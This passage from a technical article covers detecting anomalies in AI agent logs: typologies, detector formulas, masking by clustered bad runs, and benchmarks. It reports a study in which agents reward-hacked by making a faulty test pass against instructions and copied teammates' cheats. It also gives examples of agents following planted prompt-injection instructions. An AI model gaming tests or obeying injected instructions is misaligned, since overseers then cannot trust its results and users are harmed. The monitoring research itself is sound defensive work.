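| Local | IV | Some cases lie far enough out to be Type I |
| Global | I or IV | Depends on where the random values fall |
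| Dependency | IV | Types V and VI are the equivalents with categories, which the recipe does not cover |
| Clustered | VII | Each member is unusual by itself, so Types I and IV can also fit |

The split of global anomalies into types follows from how they are generated. In a column with both negative and positive values, one random draw in eleven falls outside the range of the original data. With ten such columns, about 61% of global anomalies will have at least one value outside that range, which makes them Type I. Most of the others combine values that are not extreme individually, which makes them Type IV.

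Clustered anomalies fit Foorthuis's typology least well. In most of its aggregate anomalies, the individual cases look normal, but a run with 20 steps and 100 seconds would look odd even on its own. One subtype of Type VII covers small clusters of individually deviant cases, though Foorthuis allows that some analysts may prefer to treat them as separate Type IV cases.

The word "local" is also ambiguous. In Han and colleagues' scheme, a local anomaly is a case that deviates from its neighbours in the data. Foorthuis notes that other authors use the word for any unusual combination of common values, or for a value that is unusual at its time or place. A supplier who says a product detects local anomalies could mean any of these.

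The main gap in the *ADBench* scheme for agent logs is that it doesn't cover categorical data. Its recipes work with numbers, so it has no name for a call to a tool the agent has never used before, or for an address change that includes a refund. But it highlights whether anomalies resemble one another, which Foorthuis's nine types leave to the subtypes. This affects the choice of detector, because similar anomalies can hide one another. It therefore helps to record both the type of each deviation and whether to expect one case or many similar ones.

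### What the typology leaves out

Foorthuis defines the types only by properties of the data, without using causes, algorithms or expert knowledge, so the same nine types apply to Dutch income records and the brightness of stars. Leaving out causes is also sensible because the data rarely contain enough information to establish them.

The type of an anomaly doesn't show whether it was harmful or intentional. An address change that includes a refund is Type V whether the customer asked for both in one message, the agent followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a document, or a software fault mixed up two customers' requests. Someone has to read the run to tell these cases apart.

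Rarity can be misleading. Gronewald and colleagues also tested the nine detectors on an artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalous by design. For five of the detectors, between 96 and 99 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate and simply involved one of 17 rarely used accounts. Those entries were anomalies in the sense that they were rare, but checking them would have taken up nearly all of an auditor's review without finding anything wrong.

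Foorthuis (2026), in *Data Quality Assessments*, restates the nine types unchanged and states this limit explicitly. An anomaly may be a statistical fluke, or it may correctly record a world more varied than the analyst assumed.

Foorthuis also makes the stronger claim that anomalies of these types are "universally deviant, regardless of the given problem", but this is true only once the dataset is fixed. Foorthuis accepts that scaling and converting data can create or remove anomalies, and therefore assumes that the analyst starts from the original data. An agent's run has no original table, because someone has to choose the columns. Two companies with the same agent could choose different columns and assign the same run to different types, and neither would be wrong. Even with the same columns, they could disagree about borderline cases, because there is no natural point at which a category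 becomes rare.

Even after the columns are fixed, an anomaly's type does not determine whether a detector will find it. Gronewald and colleagues planted two kinds of anomaly that belong to the same subtype of Type II. In one, the entry's main account was new to the ledger; in the other, the account on the opposite side of the entry was new. On the three smaller ledgers, three detectors put every entry with a new main account in their top 100. No detector found more than 15% of the entries with a new opposite account.

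The difference came from how the researchers converted the accounts into numbers. Each main account had its own column, so a new one stood out. There were too many opposite accounts for that, so only the 20 most common had columns, and a new one could be recognised only by its low frequency. A retailer that groups all rarely used tools under "other" would have the same problem with a tool the agent had never called before.

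Deviations in meaning are the most serious gap for agents. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* distinguishes them from deviations in low-level features, using pictures of cats and a dog. The dog is the anomaly, but a white cat is more similar to the dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats. Similarly, an agent may reply "Your refund was refused because the item was worn" in two runs, and the reason may be true in one and invented in the other. Foorthuis notes that finding such deviations may require theory, rules or labelled examples.

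The retailer can sometimes make an anomaly that depends on meaning detectable in the data by logging more information. If the returns period is 30 days, the late refund with the invented reason becomes a Type VI anomaly once the log includes the delivery date. Approvals and late requests are both common, but they rarely occur together because the agent normally declines late requests. However, the retailer added the date because it knew the returns policy.

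### How researchers classify anomalies in agent logs

No published study appears to have tested Foorthuis's typology on agent logs, so the examples from the retailer's log apply the typology but are not evidence that it works for agents. Nobody has measured how often each type occurs in real runs, or whether some types are more common in harmful runs.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026. Nine are mainly about detecting anomalies in agents' runs, and the review sorts these by what the detector is meant to find. Two concern failures to carry out a task, five concern safety risks, and two cover both. The review also separates detectors that use measurable signals, such as repeated calls, from those in which a language model interprets the run. Neither division depends on data types. Wang and colleagues observe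 that some behaviour is anomalous only in relation to the task's purpose, the kind of deviation that a data-only typology handles worst.

*A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) defines an anomaly as anything that interrupts a task or keeps the agent from completing it effectively. It sorts anomalies by whether they arise in an agent's reasoning, planning, actions, memory or environment, or between agents, for example in their communication. By this definition, the customer who returned 40 items caused no anomaly, because the agent got everything right.

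This scheme is more useful for repairs, since planning faults and memory faults need different fixes. It is less useful for choosing label-free detectors, because an operator has to know that a run failed, and often why, before classifying it. The retailer could use Foorthuis's types to decide what to look for and the AgentOps categories to classify problems that a reviewer has confirmed.

Some work on agents is closer to Foorthuis's approach. *TraceAegis* (2025) treats a run as normal only if, among other things, its tools and their order match patterns from earlier runs with the same goal. In Foorthuis's terms, using the wrong tool for the goal would be Type V. Using familiar tools in an unfamiliar order would be Type IX, if each row of the data describes one action.

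One obstacle to a proper test is the lack of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. *TrajAD* (2026) reports this shortage and creates its own anomalies by altering correct runs. Researchers could use the same method to plant all nine types in an agent's log, as Gronewald and colleagues did with a few subtypes in ledgers.

### From feared harms to types

The typology is most useful if the retailer starts from the harms it fears. It can list them, write down the trace each would leave in the log, and then classify each trace by type.

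| Harm | Trace in the log | Type | Columns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a refund | 60 refunds for one order | I | Refunds per order |
| The agent obeys a planted instruction to send out customer data | An outgoing email during an order lookup | V | Task, tools |
| The agent promises a refund after the payment has failed | A payment error and a reply that promises money | V | Payment result, promise in reply (yes or no) |
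| The agent approves late returns for invented reasons | Approval 45 days after delivery | VI | Decision, delivery date |
| One copy of the agent uses an old returns policy | More approvals than other copies | VIII | Agent copy, decision |
| Thieves take over customer accounts | Many address changes with refunds minutes later | IX | Customer number, task, time |
| The agent refuses a refund for a false but plausible reason | None in the present columns | – | Text of the reply and facts about the item |

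The same harm can look different depending on what the agent usually does. If the retailer's agent had never sent an email before, the theft of customer data would show up as a Type II anomaly. If it emailed customers during most lookups, sending an email during a lookup would look normal, and the retailer would also need to record the recipient's address to detect the theft.

Writing down the trace often reveals that a column is missing. Gronewald and colleagues' artificial ledger contained 20 payments that referred to an unrelated transaction. No label-free detector ranked more than one of them among its first 1,000 entries, and a model trained on labelled examples ranked none there. Each row described one entry without the details of the transaction it referred to, and no choice of detector could have replaced that missing information. The researchers then compared each payment with the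 transaction it referred to and counted the differences. When they ranked the entries by this count, all 20 were in the first 1,000. They designed this check after seeing what the detectors had missed, so it would probably do less well on a new problem.

For some harms, the retailer doesn't need an anomaly detector. If it can specify exactly what trace the harm leaves in the log, as with approvals more than 30 days after delivery, a fixed rule takes less work and is easier to explain. A detector is more useful when the trace can take many forms, as with unexpected combinations of task and tool. If a harm leaves no trace in the log, as with the false reason for a refusal, the retailer has to record more or have someone check a sample of replies against the facts.

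A list of feared harms contains only what somebody has thought of. Foorthuis makes a similar point about fixed rules, noting that an analyst who allows only the values A and B, and then finds a C, learns nothing surprising. The retailer can partly remedy this by also working in reverse, from the nine types to possible causes. Types II, III, IV and VII do not appear in the table of harms, so for each it can ask what might produce such a deviation. A run that takes 600 seconds for three steps could mean that a tool is slow, or that the agent is doing something the log does not record. A tool the agent has never called before could mean that a colleague has connected it without telling anyone.

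Few companies would have listed a false police tip as a harm to look for. But if a log had recorded the kind of website as well as the action, a form submitted to a police department might still have stood out as a Type V anomaly.

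## Detecting isolated and clustered deviations

A deviation of any type can occur once or many times. If the retailer's agent takes 400 steps in a single run, that run is an isolated anomaly, which lies far from all other runs. If a faulty tool sends sixty runs into the same 400-step loop, they are clustered anomalies, which form a small group of similar runs. Most general detectors find isolated anomalies easily. Clustered anomalies can hide one another, an effect known as masking, and some widely used detectors may then give them lower anomaly scores than ordinary runs.

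### How five detectors score a run

The five detectors below take a table with one row of numbers per run and return a score for each row. None needs labels, but they rest on different assumptions about where anomalies lie.

Nearest-neighbour detection measures how far a run is from the runs most like it:

*s*(*x*) = *d*ₖ(*x*)

Here *d*ₖ(*x*) is the distance from run *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, usually the straight-line distance across the scaled columns. If *k* is 5, an ordinary lookup whose fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.1 units away scores 0.1, while the run for the customer with 40 returns, whose fifth-nearest neighbour is 8 units away, scores 8. The method assumes that an anomaly is far from almost every other run, including other anomalies.

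Using one yardstick for the whole log causes trouble when some tasks vary more than others. An ordinary refund might be 1 unit from its fifth neighbour, because refunds differ more than lookups do. A strange lookup that is 0.5 units from its neighbours, five times the usual distance for a lookup, would then score lower than an ordinary refund. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing how crowded a run's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

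reachₖ(*x*, *o*) = max(*d*ₖ(*o*), *d*(*x*, *o*))

densityₖ(*x*) = 1 / (average of reachₖ(*x*, *o*) over the *k* neighbours *o* of *x*)

LOFₖ(*x*) = (average of densityₖ(*o*) over those neighbours) / densityₖ(*x*)

The first line sets a minimum for each distance, so that two very close runs don't produce an enormous density. The strange lookup has a density of 1/0.5, or 2, and its neighbours have a density of 1/0.1, or 10, so its LOF is 5. An ordinary refund has the same density as its neighbours and a LOF of 1. The assumption is that an anomaly lies in a sparser spot than the runs around it, however sparse or dense that part of the log is.

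An isolation forest measures no distances. It draws a random sample of runs, usually 256, picks a column at random, and splits the sample at a random value between that column's minimum and maximum. It then splits each part again in the same way until every run is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A run with extreme values tends to end up alone after a few splits. The forest repeats this with about 100 samples and averages the number of splits, *h*(*x*):

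*s*(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(*ψ*)), where *c*(*ψ*) = 2*H*(*ψ* − 1) − 2(*ψ* − 1)/*ψ*

The sample size is *ψ*, and *H*(*m*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. *c*(*ψ*) is a typical path length for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 runs. A run that needs four splits on average scores 0.76, and one that needs twelve scores 0.44. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012) states the assumption that anomalies are "few and different".

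Per-feature tail methods examine one column at a time and ask how extreme each value is. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, describe a version with no settings to tune. For each column *j*, it calculates the share of runs with a value no higher than that of run *x*, *L*ⱼ(*x*), and the share with a value no lower, *R*ⱼ(*x*). It then adds up logarithms over the columns in three ways:

*O*left = −Σ ln *L*ⱼ(*x*)

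*O*right = −Σ ln *R*ⱼ(*x*)

*O*auto = the same sum, with *L*ⱼ for columns that have a long lower tail and *R*ⱼ for the others

The score is the largest of the three. If a run has more steps than any other in a log of 10,000, the steps column adds −ln(1/10,000), or 9.2, to its right-hand sum. For a run in the middle of the range, the column adds only 0.7. ECOD therefore assumes that anomalies have extremely high or low values in individual columns and that the columns are independent. It is fast, and a reviewer can see which column produced a high score. But it would miss the $90 refund in the shop that sells only socks and coats, because $90 is in the middle of the range.

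A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data and scores runs by how far outside they fall. With the usual choice of similarity measure, the score is

*s*(*x*) = *ρ* − Σ *α*ᵢ exp(−*γ*‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²)

The sum measures how similar run *x* is to the runs used for fitting, and *ρ* is the similarity at the boundary. Fitting chooses the weights *α*ᵢ, which add up to 1, and gives runs well inside the boundary a weight of zero. The setting *γ* determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The setting *ν* is the largest share of the fitted runs that may fall outside the boundary, and it limits each weight to 1/(*νn*) for *n* runs. The method assumes that normal runs fill a region that a smooth boundary can enclose, and that anomalies lie outside it.

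### How sixty bad runs hide one another

Suppose sixty of the retailer's customers paste the same text from a web forum into their messages in the same week. The text tricks the agent into refunding the postage on 45 old orders. All sixty runs take 92 steps and about 280 seconds, and no other run in the log of 10,000 takes more than 63 steps. After scaling, the sixty runs are 0.02 units from one another and 8 units from the nearest ordinary run.

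With *k* = 5, the nearest-neighbour detector works well for the first five copies. Each has at most four other copies to match, so its fifth neighbour is an ordinary run and its score is about 8. When the sixth copy arrives, every copy has five close matches and the score falls to 0.02, a fifth of an ordinary lookup's score. The remaining 54 copies barely change the score.

LOF fails at the same point because each copy's neighbours are other copies with the same density. Each copy therefore scores about 1, as an ordinary run does.

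The isolation forest loses less. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) discusses an exact formula for the average number of splits on a run's path in a single column, for trees that contain every run and have no maximum depth. Each gap between neighbouring values adds its length divided by the distance from the run to the gap's far end. If the sixty durations were evenly spaced a fraction of a second apart, the gaps between them would add between 4.7 and 8 splits to each run's path, enough to make the runs look much less isolated.

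But a tree that draws only 256 of the 10,000 runs contains about 1.5 copies on average (256 × 60/10,000). About a fifth of the trees contain none, and a third contain exactly one, with no other copies to mask it. Subsampling was introduced partly to save time and memory, but it also weakens masking.

In ECOD, the copies' estimated upper-tail probability in the steps column rises from 1 in 10,000 to 60 in 10,000. This lowers the column's contribution to their anomaly score from 9.2 to 5.1, still far above the 0.7 for a typical run.

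Whether the support vector machine detects the sixty copies depends on *ν*. At 0.5, a common default, each weight is at most 1/5,000, so the copies together hold at most 1.2% of the total weight and stay outside the boundary. At 0.01, which might seem more sensible for a log with few bad runs, they can hold up to 60%, enough for the boundary to include them.

| Detector | Where anomalies should lie | Effect of the sixty copies |
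|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 5 | Far from almost all other runs | Score collapses at the sixth copy |
| LOF, *k* = 5 | In sparser spots than their neighbours | Copies look ordinary from the sixth onwards |
| Isolation forest, 256 runs per tree | Where a few random splits separate them | Score falls slightly |
| ECOD | At the ends of columns | Score falls but stays high |
| One-class support vector machine | Outside a smooth boundary | Depends on *ν* |

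Szalai and Horváth tested a similar situation with artificial data in which all the anomalies formed one tight cluster. The AUROC was 0.983 for ECOD, 0.956 for the isolation forest, 0.365 for LOF and 0.002 for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked nearly every anomaly below nearly every normal case, so a reviewer working down its list would have reached the anomalies last.

Real data can produce the same reversal. In *PIDForest*, Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019) compared detectors on 567,479 network connections, of which 2,211 (0.4%) were attacks. The isolation forest reached an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.231 for nearest neighbours and 0.353 for LOF, probably because automated attacks repeat almost exactly. Rare anomalies can therefore mask one another if there are more copies than the number of neighbours the detector counts.

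*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of scoring methods, notes that detectors built on rarity usually work when anomalies make up 1% to 10% of the data but may fail above 30%, as in attacks that flood a server with requests. The survey also describes swamping, in which a group of anomalies pulls the estimated average towards itself, so that normal cases on the far side look anomalous. The retailer would then get false alerts about ordinary lookups and also miss the bad runs.

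### Ways to uncover a hidden group

The most direct remedy for nearest neighbours and LOF is to increase *k*. Each of the sixty copies has 59 others, so at *k* = 60 the 60th neighbour is an ordinary run and the distance is 8 again. This works only if the score is the distance to the *k*-th neighbour. Some versions instead average the distances to all *k* neighbours, and 59 distances of 0.02 and one of 8 average only 0.15, barely above the score of an ordinary lookup.

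A larger *k* can also give high scores to runs that are rare but correct. If the log contains 40 correctly handled gift-card refunds that resemble nothing else, they will have high scores at *k* = 60. The retailer doesn't know the size of a hidden group in advance, so it could score the log at *k* = 5, 20 and 100 and compare the rankings. Runs that rise sharply in the ranking between two values of *k* probably belong to a small group.

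Smaller samples help too, though not on every dataset. Szalai and Horváth's own detector, RIFT, connects the cases in a network with the shortest possible total length and uses the connections to measure how isolated each case is. One version averages the scores over networks built from small samples. On mammography data with many nearly identical anomalies, reducing the sample from 256 cases to four raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.914. On satellite data, the same change lowered it from 0.677 to 0.611, because small samples lose the finer structure of normal data.

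Gopalan and colleagues tested an isolation forest with different sample sizes on artificial data, in which they hid 30 identical anomalies among 970 random cases. The forest found the anomalies with small samples but had trouble as the samples grew. The test was severe because the anomalies had the value 0 in all ten columns while the other cases had −1 or 1, so the anomalies had no extreme value in any single column for the forest to cut off.

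Another option is to change how the isolation forest splits the data. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) found that choosing columns or split points less randomly made some clustered anomalies easier to identify.

Removing duplicates before scoring turns sixty identical runs into one, which is then isolated. It also prevents LOF from dividing by a distance of zero. The retailer should keep the number of copies in a separate column, since identical refunds are suspicious partly because there are so many of them.

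But deduplication also changes the normal data. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, removed all duplicates from 52 datasets before comparing detectors. This removed 234 of the 683 cases in a breast cancer dataset, and anomalies made up 53% of the remainder. In the retailer's log, thousands of similar lookups might shrink to a few hundred distinct rows, making ordinary behaviour look less common than it is. Exact matching would also miss copies that differ by a second or a word. Rounding the columns first would catch more of them, but could merge runs that differ in important ways.

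Another remedy is to divide the retailer's log into clusters and list those that are small, tight and far from the large ones. A reviewer then reads two or three runs from each, so checking the sixty bad runs takes little more work than checking a single odd one. Most of these small clusters will be harmless, such as runs in which customers return the same faulty kettle.

Gopalan and colleagues' detector, PIDForest, does something similar without first choosing a cluster size. It looks for boxes in the data that are large but nearly empty. With every column scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sparsity of a box is its volume divided by the number of runs inside, and the ideal score for a run is the highest sparsity of any box that contains it. The whole log has a sparsity of 1/10,000. If a box covers the upper third of the step counts and contains only the sixty bad runs, its sparsity is 0.33/60,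 or 55 times as high. The sixty runs therefore score highly even if they are packed tightly together, because the box includes the empty space around them. PIDForest approximates this score with random trees, and it consistently found the 30 identical anomalies in the artificial test.

### What the benchmarks add

*ADBench*, published in 2022, was the first large comparison to separate these strengths and weaknesses by type of anomaly. Han and colleagues ran 98,436 experiments with 30 detectors, 14 of them unsupervised. They fitted each detector to 70% of a dataset, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this three times. They used the default settings, as an operator without labels would probably have to.

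On the original datasets, which mix unknown types of anomaly, no unsupervised detector was statistically better than the rest. The detectors differed clearly when the researchers planted one type of anomaly at a time. LOF was the best unsupervised detector for local anomalies, which differ only from their immediate surroundings, but it did poorly on clustered ones. Nearest neighbours did best on global anomalies, which are scattered widely, and the one-class support vector machine did best on clustered anomalies.

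For local and global anomalies, the best unsupervised detector usually beat detectors that had some labelled examples. For clustered anomalies, a few labels were enough for a detector to beat the best unsupervised one, because the members of a cluster resemble one another. Once a reviewer confirms one of the retailer's sixty bad runs, a search for similar runs should therefore find most of the others.

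Han and colleagues also repeated each anomaly up to six times in both the training and the test data. At sixfold duplication, the median AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell by 16.43%, which would take a detector from 0.80 to roughly 0.65. Detectors with partial labels lost 0.05%, and fully supervised ones gained 0.13%. Han and colleagues suggest that duplication breaks the assumption that anomalies are a small minority. That is plausible, since sixfold duplication raises the share of anomalies from 10% to 40% in a dataset that starts at 10%. But duplication also creates groups of identical cases, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The network attacks made up only 0.4% of the data, which suggests that similarity alone can cause much of the decline.

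These results are four years old, and later work changes some of the advice. Bouman and colleagues compared 32 detectors on real anomalies instead of planted ones. Nearest neighbours did best on the datasets they classed as local, and an extended isolation forest, which can split the data along slanted lines, did best on those they classed as global. In *ADBench*, LOF led on local anomalies and nearest neighbours on global ones, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Bouman and colleagues sorted whole datasets into two groups after seeing which detectors did well on them, so their "local" and "global" don't mean quite the same as those in *ADBench*. They also removed duplicates beforehand, so their good results for nearest neighbours don't apply to a log full of repeated failures.

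Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026, *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*) tested a new detector on *ADBench*'s four types of planted anomaly, using 46 datasets. The table shows their average AUROC for three of the types, beside Szalai and Horváth's result for a single tight cluster. Dependency anomalies are unusual combinations of ordinary values.

| Detector | Global | Dependency | Clustered | One tight cluster |
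|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.999 | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.002 |
| LOF | 0.916 | 0.879 | 0.447 | 0.365 |
| Isolation forest | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.969 | 0.956 |
| ECOD | 0.990 | 0.597 | 0.947 | 0.983 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.987 | 0.624 | 0.956 | not tested |

The support vector machine's lead on clustered anomalies now looks doubtful. The isolation forest had a slightly higher average AUROC, and principal component analysis was higher still, at 0.979, but the support vector machine came first on a measure that gives more weight to precision. These small differences are a poor reason to choose one detector over another.

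The nearest-neighbour row is more informative because its AUROC was 0.835 when the planted clusters were about as spread out as normal data, but 0.002 when the cluster was tight. A benchmark result for "clustered anomalies" therefore depends heavily on how alike the anomalies are. The last column is more relevant to an operator whose agent repeats a failure almost word for word.

The detectors that withstand clusters best are weak on other kinds of anomaly. ECOD scored 0.597 on dependency anomalies, not much better than guessing, while nearest neighbours scored 0.895. In their 2026 accounting tests, Gronewald and colleagues found that one common kind of anomaly can fill the top of a ranking and push out the others. The retailer could reasonably start by running both an isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour detector and reviewing the top of each list separately. If it averaged the two scores,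 a low score from one detector could cancel a high score from the other.

None of these benchmarks used agent logs, so the rankings may not apply exactly to them. Masking should work the same way in agent logs, because it depends only on the distances between rows.

### Why agents produce clusters

Copies of an agent that run the same model with the same prompt are likely to make the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, whereas human clerks who misread a returns policy may each misread it differently. A planted instruction has a similar effect, because every run that reads the document containing it may carry out the same unwanted action. Agents that share notes, messages or code can also learn a bad method from one another.

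Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the last of these routes in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs or tamper with the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

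Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that worked over three rounds and could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

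A shared prompt could produce clusters without copying. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 did. The retailer could create a cluster of bad refunds by adding a careless line to its agent's prompt.

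The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and the ranking of models may depend on the task. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

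Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat had already been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

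In the largest experiment, which is the most useful for thinking about detectors, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. When the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the free agents (about 21) cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. By the end, three rounds later, 30% (about 57) did, which is almost the size of the retailer's hidden group.

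Vaid did not run anomaly detectors on these agents, but they would probably work poorly, judging by how fast the cheating spread. At the start, the planted cheat is a single case among 256 and could be an isolated anomaly. One round later it has about 21 imitators, so if the logged columns make the cheats look alike, a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 5 would already miss them. After three more rounds, cheats make up about 23% of the 256 cases, well above the 1% to 10% at which rarity-based detectors should work, according to the 2019 survey. In the teams where 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, the honest agents would be the anomalies. Larger samples or a larger *k* cannot fix that, so the retailer would need a record of normal behaviour from before the cheating began.

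Removing duplicates might not help much either. In Vaid's first experiment, the agents that cheated shared a method, but each wrote original code, even if it had been shown a working cheat. A detector that compares the wording of the code could treat the cheats as many different programs, while one that compares a few counts could treat many runs as identical, including honest ones. To make the cheats stand out as a group, the data would need a column for what they have in common, such as whether the code mentions values from the tests. Vaid's own check looked for signs of this kind and passed suspicious code to language models for confirmation. Its precision was 0.78 in the first experiment and, after a revision, at least 0.994 in the next six, but Vaid knew exactly which behaviour to look for.

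The experiments are limited as evidence about deployed agents because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An agent like the retailer's, which starts each run afresh, may therefore be less exposed than a team that works from a shared record.

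When agents share a record, reviewers can use it to find more bad runs. In the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Once a reviewer has confirmed one bad run, the runs that read its output are therefore the best to check next, even if their anomaly scores are low. Reviewers can identify these runs only if the log records which earlier work each run has read.

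## Detecting odd combinations of categories and numbers

The lookup in the example log that took four steps and 26 seconds is a mixed-variable anomaly, Type VI in Foorthuis's typology. Each of its values is common, but the numbers are typical of a refund. An ordinary lookup takes two steps and nine seconds. The agent may have issued a refund and recorded it as a lookup, or searched again because the customer misspelt a name.

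A detector that examines one column at a time will not find this run. ECOD, which adds up how extreme each number is, would give it the same score as any refund that took four steps and 26 seconds. Distance-based detectors consider the columns together, but Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *uLEAD-TabPFN* that they can also miss cases that break a relationship between columns. These detectors also need numbers as input, so they cannot use the name of a task directly.

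### How the coding of the task decides the score

Most analysts turn categories into numbers and then apply a general detector. Ferrari and Nicolodi (2026), in *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data*, warn that this can make the anomaly scores depend on how the categories are coded. The most common choice, one-hot coding, gives each task its own column, with a 1 for runs of that task and a 0 for all others. Two runs with different tasks then differ by 1 in two columns, which puts them √2 (about 1.41) apart. *Learning Unified Distance Metric for Heterogeneous Attribute Data Clustering* (2026) notes that one-hot coding makes every pair of categories equally far apart, so a refund is no closer to an address change than to a lookup.

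Suppose the standard deviations in the example log are 1.25 steps and 10 seconds, and the retailer divides both columns by them. If every ordinary run has the typical values for its task, the distance between the odd lookup and the ordinary lookups is

√((2/1.25)² + (17/10)²) = 2.33

The odd lookup has the same numbers as an ordinary refund, so its distance from the refunds depends only on how the retailer codes the task. A nearest-neighbour detector scores the lookup by its distance from the nearest large group. Suppose also that the retailer reviews the 200 highest-scoring runs, and that the 200th scores 1.8.

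| Coding of the task | Closest group | Score of the odd lookup | In the top 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Refunds | 0 | No |
| Lookup = 1, address change = 2, refund = 3 | Address changes | 1.12 | No |
| One-hot | Refunds | 1.41 | No |
| One-hot, each column divided by its standard deviation | Lookups | 2.33 | Yes |

Numbering the tasks gives them an order they don't have, in which a lookup is closer to an address change than to a refund. Dividing the one-hot columns by their standard deviations works better here because it increases the distance between a lookup and a refund from 1.41 to 2.99. The ordinary lookups are then the closest group, and the score rises to 2.33. Giving the task more weight would not raise the score further.

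As with rare retries, this scaling exaggerates rare tasks. If a task occurred only three times in 10,000 runs, those three runs would be about 58 units from all the others and would go to the top of the list.

Another option is the Gower distance, which needs no one-hot columns. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives the formula. With equal weights, it is the average of the differences *d*ⱼ over the *m* columns:

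*g* = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₘ)/*m*

For a category, *d*ⱼ is 0 if the two cases match and 1 if they do not. For a number, it is the difference divided by the column's range. If the runs in the log take 2 to 63 steps and 5 to 240 seconds, the odd lookup is 0.33 from the refunds but only 0.035 from the ordinary lookups. The customer with 40 returns is 0.46 from the ordinary refunds, 13 times as far as the odd lookup is from the ordinary lookups. Dividing by the range also makes the distance sensitive to extreme values, because a single 400-step run elsewhere in the log would shrink the steps column's contribution to about a sixth of its original size.

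Newer detectors have not solved the problem. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) tests OutFormer, a detector pretrained to work on new tables without refitting. OutFormer had no special training for categories. With one-hot coding, it beat an isolation forest on five of seven datasets with many categories. The paper concludes that such detectors should learn to handle categories during pretraining.

Ferrari and Nicolodi use the probability of each category instead of an arbitrary numeric code. If a column has *ℓ* categories and a run's category has probability *π*, their formula for the column's score reduces to 1/*π* − *ℓ*. In the example log, a lookup scores −1.3, a refund 0.3 and an address change 7. However, the method scores each column separately and takes a weighted sum, so a run with ordinary values in every column should get an ordinary total, and the method would probably miss the odd lookup.

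### Counting combinations with SECODA

SECODA, a detector designed by Foorthuis and described in *The Impact of Discretization Method* (Foorthuis, 2020), counts combinations instead of measuring distances. It divides each numerical column into a few bins, joins a run's categories and bins into one label, such as "lookup, first bin for steps, second bin for seconds", and counts how many runs have the same label. It repeats this with narrower bins each time, then averages the counts, giving more weight to the rounds with narrower bins. The rarest combinations have the lowest averages, so a lower score means a more anomalous run.

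By default, the bins have equal width. In the example log, the seconds column runs from 5 to 240, so with two bins the boundary is at 122.5 seconds. The odd lookup is then in the same bin as nearly all 6,000 lookups, and it leaves that bin only when there are 12 bins, each about 20 seconds wide. The run for the customer with 40 returns took 240 seconds, so it is in a nearly empty bin from the first round and gets a much more extreme score than the odd lookup.

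SECODA can also use equal-frequency bins, which all contain the same number of runs. With five bins of 2,000 runs, the lookups fill the first three, because they are the fastest runs. The last bin holds the slowest 2,000 runs, nearly all of them refunds. The odd lookup is the only lookup in that bin, so its label is already unique. But the 240-second refund is in the same bin as hundreds of 26-second refunds, so its label looks ordinary.

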